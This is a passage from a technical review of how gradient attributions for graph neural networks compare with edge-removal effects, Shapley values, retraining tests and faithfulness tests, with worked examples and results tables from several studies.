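IG's path strengthens all 604 connection classes at the same time, while the test removes one class and leaves the other 603 intact. Most of the path therefore runs through networks much weaker than the one in the test. The first-order score takes its gradient in the intact network, which is much closer to a network with one class missing. Suppose one connection contributes 3 to the output, and two other connections in series together contribute 4. The removal effects and the first-order scores are both 3, 4 and 4. The IG scores are 3, 2 and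 2, because the joint path splits the 4 between the two connections in series, so IG ranks the least influential connection first.

IG is exact along a path that changes a single class, so only the joint path and numerical error can cause disagreement. The total numerical error was small. In the median case with held-out means, the sum of the scores missed the value that completeness requires by about 0.6% of the intact output. Numerical error could still have changed the ranking of connections with effects near zero.

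Matching IG to the replacement does not solve this problem, because matched IG also changes all the connections together. For counterfactual replacement, its path starts with every connection carrying the current it had in the other video. In six of the ten models, the second behaviour's output was at most about 2% of the first's, so the output may have been many times larger at the start of the path than at the end. This could be why matched IG had a correlation of only 0.118 for this replacement.

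Research on language models often uses "integrated gradients" to mean a different calculation. Zhang and Wang run a separate path for each component, a version that *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* calls "singleton IG". It serves as an accurate but slow comparison. Zhang and Wang say it takes about 25 days per task on one graphics processor for models with at least 8 billion parameters. Its accuracy is not evidence that the joint version, the usual one for GNN edges, is also accurate.

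Dhawan also silenced whole cell types, which resembles removing a node with all its outgoing edges. IG scores for the cell types had a Spearman correlation of 0.60 with the measured effects and an AUROC of 0.80. Silencing a type is a larger change than removing one connection class, and many types feed directly into the part of the model that produces the output. Either difference could have lowered the agreement.

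The results come from one architecture and two outputs, and the held-out videos show the same kinds of moving stripes as the test videos. The results are strong evidence that a mismatch can ruin a ranking, but how much the ranking suffers could be quite different in a GNN that classifies molecules.

### Two gate positions and two removals in GNNs

Di Mauro and colleagues looked for the same kind of mismatch in trained GNNs, using two interventions, structural deletion and message suppression. To illustrate the mismatch, suppose the output is the sum of two nodes' neighbour averages. One node has three neighbours, each with the value 5, and the other has two neighbours with the values 3 and 1.

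| Neighbour whose edge is removed | Effect of structural deletion | Effect of message suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the 5s | 0 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.5 |

The edge from the 3 ranks first for structural deletion, and an edge from a 5 ranks first for message suppression. Testing each of these edges with both kinds of removal gives four results.

| Ranking built for | Tested by structural deletion | Tested by message suppression |
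|---|---|---|
| Structural deletion | 1 | 1.5 |
| Message suppression | 0 | 1.67 |

Each ranking is exactly right about the removal it was built for, and under that removal it beats the other ranking. Di Mauro and colleagues filled in such a table for every trained model. They computed IG with the gate before the normalisation and again with the gate after it, then tested both rankings under both removals. They measured deletion fidelity, the area under the curve for removals of up to half of the arcs, rather than the effect of removing only the top edge.

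Let $F_{SM}$ be the area for the ranking built for structural deletion ($S$) and tested by message suppression ($M$), and likewise for the other three combinations. Then

$$C_S = F_{SS} - F_{MS}, \qquad C_M = F_{MM} - F_{SM}, \qquad D = C_S + C_M.$$

$C_S$ is the structural ranking's advantage over the message ranking under structural deletion, and $C_M$ is the message ranking's advantage over the structural ranking under message suppression. Their sum $D$, the interaction, is positive if a ranking's relative performance improves when the test matches it. In the example, $C_S$ is 1, $C_M$ is 0.17 and $D$ is 1.17. $D$ can be positive even if only one advantage is. If $C_S$ were 2 and $C_M$ were −1, $D$ would be 1 even though the structural ranking did better on both tests.

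The study covered nine graph classification datasets, of which four were synthetic, four were molecular and one came from Reddit. GIN served as a control in all nine. Its outputs under the two removals differed only by the rounding error mentioned earlier, which is stronger evidence than a $D$ of zero, since two real differences could cancel. Di Mauro and colleagues excluded the models for the molecular dataset Tox21 because they gave nearly the same answer for every molecule. This left eight datasets for GCN and three for GATv2. The table gives the results for the target logit.

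| Dataset | Model | $C_S$ | $C_M$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs | GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 | −0.263 |
| BA-MultiShapes | GCN | 1.491 | 1.632 | 3.123 |
| SPMotif | GCN | 0.090 | 0.407 | 0.497 |
| Synth-Dist | GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 | 1.131 |
| MUTAG | GCN | 0.438 | 0.300 | 0.738 |
| Mutagenicity | GCN | 0.892 | 0.222 | 1.114 |
| BACE | GCN | 0.484 | 0.353 | 0.838 |
| Reddit-Binary | GCN | 0.572 | 0.681 | 1.253 |
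| MUTAG | GATv2 | 0.132 | 0.165 | 0.297 |
| Mutagenicity | GATv2 | 0.168 | 0.107 | 0.275 |
| BACE | GATv2 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.533 |

The interaction was positive in 10 of the 11 combinations, and for all ten training seeds in each of those 10. In nine combinations, each ranking also did better than the other under its own type of removal. Dividing an area by 0.5 gives the average difference in logits over the range of removals. Under structural deletion, the structural ranking lowered the target logit of the GCN on Mutagenicity by an average of about 1.8 more than the message ranking did. For GATv2 on the same molecules, the difference was about 0.3.

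Synth-Dist, where the model has to decide whether two house-shaped groups of nodes are close together or far apart, is one of the two exceptions. The message ranking did better there even under structural deletion. This can happen because neither ranking is exact. IG moves all the gates together, and removing many arcs at once adds interactions that neither set of scores measures. Matching the gate to the removal is therefore a sensible default, but it does not guarantee the better ranking.

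The other exception is BA-2Motifs, where the model has to tell whether a random graph contains a house or a ring. The interaction was negative on average, but its confidence interval included zero. The interaction was positive in two-layer models (0.43) and negative in models with three, four and five layers (−0.18, −0.92 and −0.38).

### The effect of the output and of single arcs

Di Mauro and colleagues repeated the analysis for the margin and the probability, and also for the logit with both arcs of each edge treated as one unit. The table gives the number of combinations, out of 11.

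| What they measured | Positive interaction | Each ranking better under its own removal |
|---|---|---|
| Target logit, single arcs | 10 | 9 |
| Margin, single arcs | 9 | 8 |
| Probability, single arcs | 10 | 9 |
| Target logit, both arcs together | 11 | 11 |

The totals look similar, but the individual results changed. In SPMotif, the interaction was 0.497 for the logit and only 0.015 for the margin. This would happen if the removals shifted the other classes' logits along with the target logit. In BA-2Motifs, the interaction was negative for the margin and positive for the probability.

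Such a reversal may seem odd, because probability always rises with the margin. It can happen when a study averages over several graphs, as with these two invented graphs and two rankings:

| | Margin before removal | After, ranking A | After, ranking B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph 1 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Graph 2 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

On average, ranking B lowers the margin more than ranking A does (3.5 versus 2), but ranking A lowers the probability more (0.23 versus 0.12). This is because the large margin drop in graph 1 barely changes a probability that is close to 1. Which ranking looks better can therefore depend on whether we measure the margin or the probability, even when the removals are identical.

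When Di Mauro and colleagues combined the two arcs of each edge, both exceptions disappeared. In BA-2Motifs, the interaction changed from −0.263 to 0.332, with a confidence interval entirely above zero. For a molecule, the combined result is the relevant one because removing both arcs corresponds to removing a bond.

The pattern was weaker for GNNExplainer, which learns a mask over the edges. Di Mauro and colleagues trained one mask for each gate position, and each mask did better under its own removal in only 4 of the 11 combinations. Repeated runs on the same graph often gave weakly correlated rankings, so this test is less informative than the one with IG. Changing only the removal, with the ranking from PyTorch Geometric's standard mask held fixed, altered the logit-based score in seven combinations. That mask only suppresses messages, so it does not match a test that deletes edges from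 the input.

Di Mauro and colleagues caution that the 11 combinations are not a random sample of GNNs or datasets, so the counts do not show how common the effect is. All three GATv2 results come from molecules, so they cannot separate the effect of the architecture from that of the data. The team also chose the logit as the main output only after an earlier analysis that they discarded. A larger deletion area means only that the output reacted more strongly to the removal, which does not make a ranking a better explanation.

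The larger limitation for checking single edges is that these areas come from removing arcs in groups. They show that the gate position affects which arcs rank in the top half, but not how well scores correlate with the effects of removing single arcs, which Dhawan measured in flyvis. They also don't show how a plain edge gradient would have performed instead of IG, a choice that made a considerable difference in flyvis.

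## What removing one element at a time does not show

Removing one node or edge leaves all the others in place, and these can make up for the missing one. A removal can therefore fail to show that a prediction depends on the removed element, and a gradient score that predicts every removal effect exactly can miss the same dependence. Whether removal effects count as "ground truth" depends on the question a researcher wants to answer.

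### Edges that can replace each other or need each other

Suppose a node has two neighbours, with gates $a$ and $b$ on their edges. In one model, a message from either neighbour is enough for the full output of 1. In another, the output needs both messages:

$$\text{either: } \min(1,\ a+b), \qquad \text{both: } \max(0,\ a+b-1).$$

A GNN can easily learn both functions, since the first equals $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b)$ and the second equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$.

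| Model | Gradient of each edge | Effect of removing each edge | Effect of removing both | Joint IG of each edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the first model, closing one gate lowers the sum of the gates from 2 to 1, which is still enough to keep the output at 1. The gradient is zero because a small change in either gate also leaves the sum above 1. Both methods therefore give each edge a score of zero, yet removing both edges together lowers the output from 1 to 0. In the second model, the removal effects add up to 2 because the shared unit is counted twice, as in the chain P, Q, R.

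Agreement with removal effects therefore shows that a gradient score predicts single removals, but not that it finds every edge the model relies on. In the first model, IG on the joint path finds the edges that exhaustive removal misses. A study that uses removal effects as ground truth would count this as an error by IG.

IG cannot distinguish the two models, however, because it gives every edge 0.5 in both. Removing the two edges together does distinguish them, because the effect of removing both, minus the sum of the two single effects, is 1 in the first model and −1 in the second. Testing all pairs takes 435 additional forward passes for a molecule with 30 bonds, and 21,945 for the 210 entries in StellarGraph's Cora example. Testing pairs can still fail when any one of three neighbours is enough for the prediction, because removing any two then has no effect.

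This kind of redundancy occurs in the house, a common benchmark structure made of a square with a triangle on top. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) reports that the square or the triangle alone led to the correct prediction in nearly all cases, just as the whole house did. Suppose a model outputs 1 if it finds either shape and 0 otherwise. The house has six edges, and the square and triangle share one of them, the beam. Removing the beam destroys both shapes, but removing any of the other five edges leaves one shape intact and so has no effect on the output.

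### Shapley values and subgraph search

The Shapley value, a concept from game theory, measures an edge's contribution in many partial graphs instead of only in the intact one. It adds the edges to an empty graph one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in output when edge $i$ arrives. For $n$ edges that form the set $E$, this gives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq E \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big],$$

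where $f(S)$ is the output with only the edges in $S$ present. For the house, the Shapley values spread the credit over all six edges:

| Edge | Removal effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Beam | 1 | 0.42 |
| Each of the two roof edges | 0 | 0.17 |
| Each of the two walls and the floor | 0 | 0.08 |

The Shapley values add up to the output of 1. A roof edge gets more than a wall edge because it completes a shape with fewer other edges. But in the example with two neighbours, each edge gets 0.5 in both models, the same as with IG, so Shapley values also don't show whether one edge is enough or both are required.

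Calculating Shapley values exactly takes one forward pass for every subset of edges. For 30 bonds, that is about 1.07 billion passes, compared with 31 for removing each bond in turn. Sampling 100 random orders takes about 3,000 passes, but the estimates then have sampling error. In the two-neighbour example, the standard error is 0.05 for each edge.

SubgraphX, a widely used explanation method, searches for an important connected group of nodes instead of scoring each element. It starts from the whole graph and explores a tree of smaller and smaller subgraphs, favouring branches with high scores. To score a subgraph, it treats the subgraph as a single player in the Shapley calculation and the surrounding nodes as the others. It samples sets of those nodes and averages how much adding the subgraph changes the output.

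Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sensitive and Decisive Patterns in Explainable AI*, compared SubgraphX with gradient methods on models of molecules and particle collisions. These models work on points in space, and linking nearby points turns each case into a graph. Their fidelity score combined comprehensiveness (removing the selected points) with sufficiency (keeping only those points). On a 100-point scale, SubgraphX scored 7 to 15 points higher than IG in all six combinations of dataset and model. They left SubgraphX out of the comparison on a larger dataset because it needed more than 72 hours for the model from a single training seed.

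Grad-CAM, which needs only gradients, did better than SubgraphX in two of the six combinations, so a search that takes more computation does not guarantee a better selection. SubgraphX also produces no consistent ranking, because the nodes it selects for a small subgraph need not appear in the larger one (Rezaei, Dizaji and colleagues, 2024, *On Discprecncies between Perturbation Evaluations of Graph Neural Network Attributions*).

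### Rebuilding a behaviour from the top of the ranking

Dhawan tested whether the most influential connections in flyvis, a network modelled on the fruit fly's visual system, could reproduce its behaviour without the rest. Dhawan kept the top-ranked connection classes, set all others to zero and played the network eight clips of moving stripes. The reduced network reproduced the full network's response to a clip if its estimated direction was within 45 degrees of the full network's, its estimated motion was between half and twice as strong, and its activity was not excessive. A set of connections passed if it did this for at least six clips. The table shows how many of the 604 classes were needed to pass in ten trained models.

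| Ranking | Median number needed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| True effects of single removals | 320 | 160–604 |
| IG | 320 | 80–604 |
| First-order gradient score | 604 | 320–604 |

Ranking by true effects did no better than IG, even though that ranking matches the ground truth by definition. The first-order score did worst, although it had correlated better with the effects of zeroing than IG had. A good match with single removals therefore did not show which connections could work together without the others. All the medians and limits are 80, 160, 320 or 604, which suggests that Dhawan tried only a few set sizes, so the true median for the exact ranking could be well below 320.

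Dhawan also built sets directly, at each step adding the connection that most increased the number of reproduced clips. None of these sets, which had up to 60 connections, passed in any of the ten models. A small working set could still exist, because a search that adds one connection at a time can miss two connections that help only together.

Passing either of two easier tests did not show that a small set of connections was a working circuit. In the first, Dhawan set the current through each removed connection to its average on the same clip instead of zero. Sixteen of 20 searches then found a set that passed, with a median size of 4.5 connections. But only 3 of those 16 sets contained any path from the light-sensitive cells to the output, so the replacement currents must have carried information about the clip. The second test required only that the output on one video stay above 80%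 of its original value. Sets of two to eight connections passed, but removing most of the network sometimes made the output more than a thousand times too large. These sets reproduced the output on at most two of the eight clips.

### Graphs unlike the training data

Removing an edge can produce a graph unlike any in the training data. The output may then change because the graph is unfamiliar, and not because the edge's information is missing. The risk is small for a paper in Cora with four links, since many other papers have three. But removing a bond from a ring of atoms may produce a graph that resembles no molecule in the dataset.

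A removal can also create evidence for another class. In BA-2Motifs, removing the edge shared by the triangle and the square of a house motif leaves a five-node ring, which marks the other class. The drop in the "house" probability then combines the effects of losing the house and creating the ring, which can't be separated using the drop alone.

In both examples, the removal effect is the model's exact response to the changed graph, but it may not reflect how the model processes ordinary graphs. A partial check is to find real graphs that resemble the one left after the removal and see whether the model processes them similarly.

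The concern is greater when a test removes many edges at once, as deletion fidelity does. Di Mauro and colleagues mention two measures that address it: Robust Fidelity, which randomizes the removal, and F-Fidelity, which fine-tunes the model. Removing a random part of the selected edges keeps the graph closer to the original, but it makes redundancy harder to detect. In the example where either neighbour is enough, removing each edge with a probability of one half removes both in only a quarter of the trials, so the average effect is 0.25, even though removing both edges always lowers the output by 1. Fine-tuning still allows all the selected edges to be removed, but it changes the weights of the model under study.

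### Retraining on the selected edges

A more thorough answer is to train a new model on the altered graphs, so that they are no longer unfamiliar to it. Researchers first did this in image recognition, and GInX-Eval does it for GNNs. Rezaei and colleagues ran two versions of the test with GCNs and GINs on five graph classification datasets. One trains a new network only on the edges that an attribution method ranks highest, and the other only on the edges it ranks lowest. Both test the new network on complete graphs.

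High accuracy after training on the top edges shows that those edges contain enough information to predict the label. High accuracy after training on the bottom edges shows that the method left out useful edges. Rezaei and colleagues stress that low accuracy proves nothing in either version, because training can fail for other reasons, such as the difference between reduced training graphs and complete test graphs.

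On BA-2Motifs, a GCN could reach its original accuracy with either Grad-CAM's top edges or its bottom edges. Grad-CAM had captured only one of the two shapes and ranked the other low. GNNExplainer performed about as well as random scores in most experiments. PGExplainer, which trains a small network to predict edge scores, captured both shapes for the GCN on BA-2Motifs, but it did no better than random when Rezaei and colleagues added a third class of graphs, with triangles. They conclude that the test can't be used to rank methods in general and should be run for a specific network, dataset and number of edges.

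Nodes that have lost all their edges can also distort the results. On MUTAG, networks trained on only a few top edges reached 65% accuracy when these isolated atoms stayed in the graph, because atom types alone help to predict the label. Without them, accuracy fell to 17%, which is worse than guessing between two classes, so lost information can't be the only cause of the drop.

The main objection to retraining is that it tests a different model. Suppose two edges carry the same information and the original model uses only the first. A correct attribution gives the first edge a score of 1 and the second a score of 0. A new model trained without the first edge will learn to use the second and reach full accuracy. The test would count this against the attribution, even though the scores are correct for the original model.

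One of Rezaei and colleagues' own experiments supports this objection. They retrained a GIN and a GCN on the edges that Grad-CAM had selected for a GIN on BA-2Motifs. With the same 30% of the edges, the GCN did far better than the GIN, so the difference came from the networks. Retraining is therefore useful for finding edges that predict the label in a dataset, while removal with fixed weights is the appropriate test for a model already in use.

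### What the model uses and what decides the label

In *When Comparing to Ground Truth Is Wrong* (2021), Faber, Moghaddam and Wattenhofer criticised the use of planted structures to judge explanations. According to the summary in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), they argued that a model may classify correctly without using the planted structure, because a constant (bias) inside the network can stand in for it.

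For example, a model for BA-2Motifs could always give "house" a logit of 1 and give "ring" a logit of 2 if the graph contains a ring and 0 otherwise. It would classify every graph correctly without detecting houses. Removing any of the house's six edges leaves the "house" logit at 1, so all six effects are zero, and an attribution that highlights the house would be wrong. If the output functional is the margin of "house" over "ring", removing the beam has an effect of 2, but only because it creates a ring.

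Finding the planted structure is also weak evidence when a trivial method can do it. A score that favours the nodes nearest the target may do well on a benchmark without using the model. If the model is poorly trained, even a perfect explanation of it may miss the structure. *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022) introduces ShapeGGen, which generates graphs designed to avoid redundant structures, trivial solutions and weak models. Removal complements such benchmarks because it can show whether a particular trained model responds to the planted structure.

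The arrangement of the planted signal affects which gradient method looks best. Higgins, Laponogov and colleagues (2026), in *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs*, planted signals in simulated gene networks. When a single gene determined the label, saliency always ranked it first, and IG did so in 70% of cases. When the signal was spread over several genes, IG did better. The table shows the average share of the total absolute score that each method gave to the planted genes.

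| Planted signal | Saliency | IG |
|---|---|---|
| Hub: one gene and its direct neighbours | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| Pathway: a group of interacting genes | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Cascade: activity that rises from gene to gene | 0.50 | 0.78 |

One would expect this pattern if the genes in a group can partly replace each other, because the gradient at the intact input is then small while IG still gives each gene a share. But the models classified every test graph correctly, and they could have done so using only a few of a pathway's genes. Higgins and colleagues' shares therefore measure how well a method finds the signal in the data, which may differ from what the model used.

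Zhu and colleagues give the two targets separate names. Sensitive patterns are the parts of the input that most influence one model's predictions, and decisive patterns are the parts that determine the label, whatever the model. If $C$ is the full set of points, $C_s$ a subset of limited size and $f$ the model, the sensitive pattern is the subset that maximises

$$\big|f(C) - f(C \setminus C_s)\big| - \big|f(C) - f(C_s)\big|.$$

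The two terms correspond to comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Zhu and colleagues used scientific annotations for the decisive patterns. These mark the atoms of two chemical groups that define the label in SynMol, and the points where particles called muons hit a detector in ActsTrack. The table shows results for EGNN, one of the three model types. Fidelity measures the match with sensitive patterns, and AUROC measures how well the scores identify the decisive points, both on a scale of 0 to 100.

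| Method | SynMol, fidelity | SynMol, AUROC | ActsTrack, fidelity | ActsTrack, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 71 | 76 | 79 | 69 |
| IG | 73 | 79 | 79 | 69 |
| Grad-CAM | 58 | 58 | 94 | 69 |
| SubgraphX | 88 | 87 | 92 | 63 |

On ActsTrack, SubgraphX was much better than IG at finding points that influenced the model but worse at finding the muon hits. To see whether the methods or the models caused this mismatch, Zhu and colleagues calculated the fidelity of the annotated points themselves. It was generally low, and lower than that of the points the explanation methods chose, although some models reached 98% accuracy. It also varied widely between models trained with different seeds. The models were thus often insensitive to the points that determine the label, and a faithful explanation of such a model has to leave those points out.

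Averaging the scores over ten models brought them closer to the decisive patterns. For IG on SynMol, the AUROC rose from 79 to 92. On ActsTrack it barely changed, from 69 to 70, so averaging does not help if the models share the same biases. The averaged scores are useful to a chemist who wants to know which atoms matter for the property, but less suitable for checking one particular model, because averaging removes what is specific to that model.

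### Explanations that pass the tests

Self-explainable GNNs produce an explanation as part of each prediction. An extractor selects a subgraph as the explanation, and a classifier predicts the label from that subgraph. In *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them*, Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) show that the explanation can be unrelated to how the model decides, and that common tests can miss this.

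The main example uses graphs of red and blue nodes, and the model must decide whether blue nodes outnumber red ones. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the label. The extractor can count the colours and select the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifier then only has to read the colour of the selected node. The predictions are always correct, but the explanation never includes a red or blue node.

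Removing one node at a time would not reveal that this model's prediction depends on the blue nodes. In a graph with ten blue nodes and four red ones, removing any one of them leaves blue in the majority, so each has an effect of zero. If the violet node is removed and the extractor selects nothing, the classifier's output falls from 1 to its default value of 0.5, giving the violet node an effect of 0.5. These results would fully agree with the misleading explanation. Revealing the dependence on blue nodes would require removing at least six of them together.

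Azzolin and colleagues trained real models to give misleading explanations like these, with little or no loss of accuracy in most cases. They then applied several tests of faithfulness. The table shows the percentage of these explanations that failed each test for GSAT, one of three types of self-explainable GNN. MNISTsp contains images of digits in graph form, and SST2P contains sentences.

| Test | Red and blue nodes | MNISTsp | MUTAG | SST2P |
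|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the explanation | 15 | 38 | 5 | 19 |
| Keep only the explanation | 12 | 65 | 21 | 51 |
| Remove random edges outside the explanation | 11 | 99 | 70 | 14 |
| Extension sufficiency test | 49 | 100 | 94 | 62 |

All the explanations were misleading by design, so an ideal test would catch 100% of them on every dataset. Removing the explanation, the test closest to deletion fidelity, caught only 5% on MUTAG. Azzolin and colleagues propose the extension sufficiency test, which keeps the explanation and adds back different parts of the remaining graph. If the explanation is sufficient, none of these additions should change the prediction. They tried 50 altered graphs per case and report that trying more raises the detection rate. The test can wrongly reject a faithful explanation if an altered graph is too unlike the training data.

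Misleading explanations also appeared without manipulation. SMGNN, trained normally on MNISTsp, highlighted background pixels and still classified 87% of the digits correctly, and 99.5% of its explanations failed the extension sufficiency test. These experiments tested models that learn to produce their own explanations. Gradient scores come from a fixed formula, so training does not directly reward a model for making them misleading, but researchers often judge gradient scores with the same tests.

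An explanation can therefore be faithful by one measure and unfaithful by another, as Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) had already shown in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*. Even the extension sufficiency test detects only explanations that omit something important. On SST2P, an ordinarily trained GSAT model selected the entire sentence as its explanation every time, and none of these explanations failed the test.
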